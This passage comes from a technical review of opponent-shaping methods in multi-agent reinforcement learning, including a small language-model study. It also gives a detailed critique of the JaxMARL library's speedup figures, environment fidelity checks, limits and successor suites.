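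(1/B) × [reward still to come in this episode, in this copy + reward in all later episodes, added up over all B copies]

and then adds up the resulting updates across the copies. According to Meulemans and colleagues, M-FOS gives the current episode too much weight, which drowns out the signal about shaping.

COALA-PG agents learned to extort naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated with each other only if they had trained in a mixed group, with both naive learners and other COALA-PG agents. In a group without naive learners, everyone defected. This is because naive learners make extortion profitable, which leads the agents away from mutual defection. An extorting agent still rewards its partner for cooperating more, so when two of them meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. With M-FOS's update rule, even the mixed group ended in defection.

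The team also tested COALA-PG in a two-player game where someone has to clean a polluted river for apples to grow. COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning with each other more fairly than agents trained by the other methods did, and they left more of it to naive learners. The naive learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by the other methods.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed the separate naive learners. Their agents played half their episodes against each other and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random, without being told which kind of partner they faced. To do well, an agent had to work out its partner's strategy during the episode and adapt. That made it a kind of fast learner, which another agent could extort. The team confirmed this in stages. They first trained a new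 agent against a frozen copy of the adaptive one, and the new agent learned to extort it. They then trained two such extorters together, and both became cooperative.

Agents in the full set-up learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. If they knew from the start whom they were facing, or trained only with each other, they ended up defecting. The set-up partly provides the varied training partners that Willi called for, and it avoids the long trials in which a co-player updates hundreds of times. Weis and colleagues have so far shown these results only in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

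Larger groups remain difficult, since Shaper's benefit shrank as Souly and colleagues added players. One alternative is Advantage Alignment, which *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents as suitable for several agents that each see only part of their surroundings. It changes the advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. If agent i's advantage at time t is Aᵢ(t), the method replaces it with

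Aᵢ(t) + βγ · Σⱼ [Σₖ γ^(t−k) Aᵢ(k)] · Aⱼ(t)

where j runs over the other agents, k over earlier steps, γ discounts distant events and β sets the strength of the effect. When things have gone well for agent i so far, it favours actions that help the others, and when they have gone badly, it favours actions that hurt them. This fits easily into PPO and needs no trials. But Lee and colleagues could not reproduce its prisoner's dilemma result on any of six seeds. They had to rebuild that experiment because its code was not public, so the fault may lie in the reconstruction.

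Shaping also works between language models, at least in simple games. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts Shaper's approach to gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. Its method, ShapeLLM, puts the memory into the prompt as the last round's moves and a running count of each outcome in the trial. Trials were short, with five episodes of 20 rounds, and training ran on a single GPU.

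In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners scored 1.00 each, while a shaper scored 3.96 and its co-player 0.10. The shaper exploited its co-player almost completely and, as with Shaper, left it worse off than under mutual defection. In Stag Hunt, the same method produced near-perfect coordination, and both players' scores rose from 1.30 to 3.96.

The evaluation was less demanding than the one for Shaper. Garcia Segura and colleagues scored pairs that had trained together, so the results do not show that a trained shaper could influence a learner it had never met. They also gave an ordinary learner a summary of the current episode to test whether extra information alone could explain the shaper's advantage, and found that it could not. But the shaper's summary covered the whole trial, so a stricter control would give the ordinary learner a summary of the whole trial too. The agents could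 only choose between two moves, and it is not known whether shaping gets easier or harder when they can talk to each other.

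## Choosing JaxMARL and reading its speed figures

Rutherford and colleagues presented JaxMARL at NeurIPS 2024 with eight families of games and five standard algorithms. None of the algorithms is a shaping method, so anyone who wants to train a meta-agent in JaxMARL has to write the loop of trials and episodes themselves.

### Games, algorithms and test sets

Most of the games are cooperative. In Hanabi, a card game, players see everyone's cards except their own. In Overcooked, two cooks make soup together. MABrax splits control of a simulated robot's joints among several agents, and SMAX imitates small battles from the video game StarCraft. The multi-agent particle environments (MPE) are simple two-dimensional worlds, some cooperative and some competitive. Switch Riddle is a small puzzle for debugging. STORM and the Coin Game are the only ones that focus mainly on partly conflicting interests.

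Two of the algorithms extend PPO. In IPPO each agent learns independently, while MAPPO trains the agents using a value estimate that can include information from all of them. The other three use Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. IQL makes a separate estimate for each agent, VDN adds the agents' estimates together, and QMIX combines them with a small neural network. VDN and QMIX learn from a single team reward, so IPPO and IQL are the natural choices for a naive learner in a game like the prisoner's dilemma.

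All the games share one interface, so switching to another takes few changes to the code. Actions, observations and rewards are dictionaries with an entry for each agent, and the `step` function takes the current state of the game and returns the next one.

This matters because researchers in the field have tended to test their methods narrowly. Rutherford and colleagues cite a survey of 75 recent papers, half of which used only one environment. Another 30% used two. Even papers that use the same popular environment can choose different maps or tasks from it, which makes biased comparisons more likely. The team therefore recommends a minimal test set for each kind of research:

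| Research setting | Minimal test set |
|---|---|
| Cooperation, with shared information during training only | SMAX (all scenarios), Hanabi (2–5 players), Overcooked |
| Cooperation with unfamiliar partners | Hanabi (2 players), Overcooked (5 basic layouts) |
| General-sum games | STORM prisoner's dilemma, STORM matching pennies |
| Cooperative robot control | MABrax |

The general-sum set has only two entries. They have different payoffs but the same grid and movement rules, so a method could pass both by exploiting some quirk of STORM. Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge that they have only one difficult environment for this setting and ask others to build more.

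### What the headline speedups measure

The largest speedup in the main benchmarks is 21,500×, for QMIX on Simple Spread, a particle game in which agents have to cover a set of landmarks. PyMARL, an older library that simulates games on the CPU, took about 1 hour 10 minutes (4,200 seconds) for one training run. JaxMARL took 130 seconds, which is about 32 times faster. The team then trained 1,024 agents in parallel on one GPU, and all of them finished in 198.4 seconds. Dividing the time by the number of runs gives

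198.4 / 1,024 ≈ 0.194 seconds per run, and 4,200 / 0.194 ≈ 21,700

which matches the reported figure apart from rounding. But no run finished in 0.194 seconds. They all took 198 seconds, so somebody who needed only one result would have waited longer than the 130 seconds of a single run. The 21,500× is a throughput speedup. About 32× of it comes from the faster single run, and the remaining factor of about 670 comes from doing 1,024 runs in roughly one and a half times the time of one.

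The other speedups can be sorted in the same way:

| Reported speedup | JaxMARL's side | Other side | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14× | One IPPO run on a particle game | One run in an existing library | Single-run |
| 31× (at most) | One IPPO run in SMAX | One PyMARL run in the StarCraft benchmark | Single-run, but different games |
| 12,500× | Many IPPO runs at once on Simple Spread | One run in MARLlib | Throughput |
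| 21,500× | 1,024 QMIX runs at once on Simple Spread | One PyMARL run | Throughput |
| 40,000× | Many runs at once in SMAX | The StarCraft benchmark | Throughput, and different games |

The throughput figures also depend on all the runs fitting in the GPU's memory at once. For someone running a single experiment, 14× is a better guide to the speedup.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the kind of speedup. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) timed a billion steps of training on the Coin Game in *SocialJax*, their suite of JAX games about social dilemmas. Training took under 3 hours, while the Melting Pot version on the same hardware took about 150 hours with one standard training library and about 1,300 with another. The speedup is therefore about 50× or about 400×, depending on which library a researcher would otherwise have used.

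### Why a single copy is slow

Rutherford and colleagues also measured how many steps per second each game can simulate. This selection from their results shows how much depends on the number of copies:

| Game | Original, 1 copy | JAX, 1 copy | JAX, 100 copies | JAX, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | 83,000 | 5,500 | 520,000 | 40 million |
| Coin Game | 20,000 | 4,700 | 410,000 | 40 million |
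| Hanabi | 2,100 | 1,400 | 110,000 | 5 million |
| Overcooked | 1,900 | 3,600 | 300,000 | 17 million |
| StarCraft-style battle, 27 against 30 units | 27 | 150 | 11,000 | 190,000 |
| STORM | – | 2,500 | 180,000 | 15 million |

A single copy of Simple Spread runs 15 times slower in JAX than in the original. A single JAX copy was slower than the original in five of the team's eight comparisons and in all nine of Guo and colleagues' games.

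A formula from Montagnani, Coletta and colleagues (2026), in *JaxMARL-BC*, a simulator of whole economies, helps explain this. They estimate training time as

T ≈ D × (τ + W/P)

where D is the number of stages that have to run one after another, τ is the fixed time it takes to launch each stage, W is the number of agent moves in a stage, and P is the number of moves the chip can process per second when it is full. With one copy of a simple game, almost all the time goes on τ. Extra copies then cost very little until W/P becomes as large as τ.

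The benchmark figures imply that a step in STORM takes 0.40 milliseconds with one copy of the environment, 0.56 with 100 and 0.67 with 10,000. The GPU does 10,000 times as much work in less than twice the time, and it may still have had spare capacity. In the large StarCraft-style battle, a step takes about 7 milliseconds with one copy but 53 with 10,000, so the GPU is already running short of capacity. An experimenter can find the right batch size by adding copies until the time per step starts to climb steeply.

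A CPU is faster than a GPU for small enough problems. Montagnani and colleagues trained an economy of 10 households in 13 seconds on a CPU and 22 seconds on a GPU. With 500 households, the CPU took 276 seconds and the GPU took 36. Compared with the original program, the JAX version with 500 households was 94 times faster on a CPU and 724 times faster on a GPU, so only a factor of 7.7 came from the GPU.

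The speedup also depends on how much of the CPU the baseline uses. The JaxMARL benchmark machine had 64 CPU cores, but the "original" column gives the speed of one copy of each game. If all 64 cores had run Simple Spread at full speed, they would have reached about 5.3 million steps per second, and the GPU's advantage would have been about 7.5× instead of 480×. Real programs don't scale perfectly, so the true figure is probably between the two.

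Mohl, Frey and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind with *JaxMARL-HFT*, a high-frequency trading simulator that extends JaxMARL. Their baselines simulated the market on 64 CPU cores and used a GPU for learning. Training entirely on the GPU was about 5 to 35 times faster with one agent of each of two types, and 200 to 240 times faster with ten of each. But existing market simulators can't train several agents at once, so the only baseline left was a CPU version the team had written itself. In a test without learning, that version became about 60 times slower when the number of agents rose tenfold, so part of the 240-fold speedup may reflect an inefficient baseline.

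Finally, the step counts in the table come from agents that act at random, with no neural networks or learning. The STORM shaping run described earlier ran at a little over 900,000 steps per second on each GPU, about a sixteenth of the benchmark's 15 million, though perhaps on different hardware. In *Assistax*, a set of assistive-robotics tasks with baselines built on JaxMARL, Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) report that simulation alone was up to 412 times faster than in comparable CPU environments, but training was only 25 times faster. A step rate measured with random actions is an upper limit on training speed, so timing a short training run gives a better estimate for planning an experiment.

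### Checking that the games are the same

Results from a fast rewrite can be compared with older results only if the game's rules are the same. For Hanabi, Rutherford and colleagues took 10,000 action sequences that trained models had produced in the original C++ version and replayed them in JaxMARL, and the states and scores matched. They also moved trained models into JaxMARL, where the models scored about as well as before.

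For each particle game, they played 1,000 episodes with random actions and checked that every observation and reward matched the established version's to within 0.0001. This is a strict test of each step, but random players may never reach some situations that trained players do. The Hanabi test covers those situations better because its actions came from trained models.

The evidence for Overcooked is less direct. The team trained agents in JaxMARL and tested them at intervals in both versions, and the agents performed similarly in each. This is reassuring for most purposes, although the rules could differ slightly without changing average performance much.

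MABrax and SMAX differ from the benchmarks they imitate. MABrax uses a different physics engine from the original robot benchmark, so scores from the two aren't directly comparable. SMAX doesn't run StarCraft. It leaves out shields, slow healing and three types of unit, and it has its own computer-controlled opponent. It always gives half the total reward for damaging the enemy and half for winning, whereas in the largest battle of the original benchmark a random player could collect about half the maximum reward almost entirely from damage.

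These changes make some scenarios much harder to learn in SMAX and others much easier. Win rates in SMAX therefore aren't directly comparable with published win rates from the StarCraft benchmark, and the 31× figure compares training times for two different games. One advantage of SMAX as a test is that its opponent uses only information that the learning side could also have. A team that copied the opponent's strategy could win half the time, so a win rate below 50% means that the agents have failed to learn something they could have learned.

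STORM deliberately differs from Melting Pot, so there is no original for it to match. A researcher moving between Pax and JaxMARL should still check that the payoffs and the agents' field of view are the same in both.

### Where the approach fits badly

JAX compiles a program for arrays of fixed shape, so the number of agents can't change during an episode. JaxMARL sets a maximum number of agents at the start, and any agent that has died or is waiting its turn submits a dummy action. In five-player Hanabi, four of the five actions at every step are dummies. A game whose population grows and shrinks a lot would waste even more computation.

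Agents that observe different amounts of data cause a related problem. In JaxMARL-HFT, some agents might observe a handful of numbers and others a long list of market messages. To batch them together, the program would have to pad the shorter observations to the length of the longest. Mohl and colleagues instead loop over the types of agent and batch only agents of the same type. This works well if there are many agents but few types.

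Memory is a bigger constraint for Q-learning because the replay buffer, which stores past experience for the learner to sample, competes with the game and the networks for GPU memory. Rutherford and colleagues left Hanabi and the largest SMAX scenarios out of their comparison of algorithms for this reason. Running more copies of the game also produces experience faster than the learner can use it well, so the Q-learning methods had to use fewer copies than PPO. One training run in SMAX took about 10 minutes with PPO and 60 with Q-learning. In Overcooked, PPO took 1 minute and Q-learning took 10. The 21,500× figure comes from QMIX, a Q-learning method, but it was measured in Simple Spread, which is small enough for the problem not to show.

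Large observations make the memory problem worse. In the game from *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025), each agent's observation contains 8,465 numbers. At four bytes per number, a million stored observations for one agent would take up about 34 gigabytes. MAPPO doesn't use a replay buffer, but the team still had to run fewer games in parallel to stay within memory.

A typical shaping experiment avoids most of these problems. It has two agents of the same kind on a small grid, and neither PPO nor evolution strategies needs a replay buffer. The limits matter more in studies of shaping with larger groups or more complex environments.

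### Successors and critics

JaxMARL-HFT is the clearest case of another field building on the library. Mohl and colleagues trained two agents on a year of orders for Amazon shares, about 400 million. One agent offers to buy and sell, and the other has to complete a large order. Both did better than standard strategies, but the first still lost about 0.2 ticks on average (a tick is the smallest possible price change) and learned to trade very rarely. Faster simulation made the experiment practical, but the learning problem was still hard. The team suggests opponent shaping as a future use, since the simulator can record which agent placed each order.

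JaxMARL-BC is a JAX version of an existing economic model called MARL-BC. It follows the same design as JaxMARL, so it is evidence for the general approach more than for the library. Montagnani and colleagues used it to complete 110 training runs in two hours, which they estimate would have taken over a month with the earlier program. The speed let them test 11 degrees of inequality in how productively households use capital, with ten random seeds for each.

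Multi-Agent Craftax uses JaxMARL's interface and algorithms, and Rutherford and Foerster are among its authors. But in the paper, Al Omari and colleagues criticise multi-agent benchmarks, arguing that they favour short tasks and that those written for GPUs do so even more. Episodes in common benchmarks often last under a thousand steps, whereas a successful game of Multi-Agent Craftax takes tens of thousands, and early decisions can matter much later.

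Their results support the complaint. MAPPO earned less than 15% of the available reward in the basic version. In a harder version where agents have to trade and specialise, the last 4 billion of MAPPO's 5 billion training steps improved its score by only 2% of the maximum, and the simpler IPPO scored higher. The team takes results like this as a sign that researchers have tuned their methods to a few popular games. The criticism also applies to STORM, because although a shaping trial is long, each of its episodes in the experiment described earlier lasted only 128 steps.

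Guo and colleagues object that JaxMARL is mainly for cooperative tasks and offers only STORM and the Coin Game for social dilemmas. Their own suite, SocialJax, has nine social dilemma environments. In one, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens before they meet, much as in STORM. Others involve shared resources, such as harvesting apples without destroying the supply. SocialJax now offers more variety for a researcher who wants to test shaping beyond the prisoner's dilemma.

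Ponse, Plaat and Moerland (2026) point out in *Jaxnasium* that many JAX suites, including JaxMARL, have their own interface, so researchers end up rewriting the same algorithm for each. Jaxnasium puts 11 suites behind a common interface, and one small PPO program can train on more than 300 of their environments. In a multi-agent game it trains independent learners by default, so it is a convenient source of naive learners but not of shaping agents.

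It is hard to tell how widely researchers use STORM. One later paper, *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), turns it into a coordination game where both agents score a point if they interact with coins of the same colour. One variant hides each agent's position from the other, so neither can react to the other's movements. The paper's experiments ran on single GPUs and took between a minute and a day. STORM may be JaxMARL's recommended general-sum test, but it has not become the standard test for shaping. The recent shaping experiments by Weis and colleagues, Garcia Segura and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues all used simpler games.

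JaxMARL has continued to grow. The documentation for version 0.2.0, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in JAX*, lists 11 environments and eight algorithms. The additions include a harder version of Overcooked and two environments for robot navigation and control, and STORM is still included. The new algorithms are all variants of Q-learning, so the library still lacks a shaping method. The command `pip install jaxmarl` installs only the environments, and users who want the algorithms must also download the source code. Unlike Pax, JaxMARL has numbered releases, so a paper can cite the release and the version number of the environment it used.
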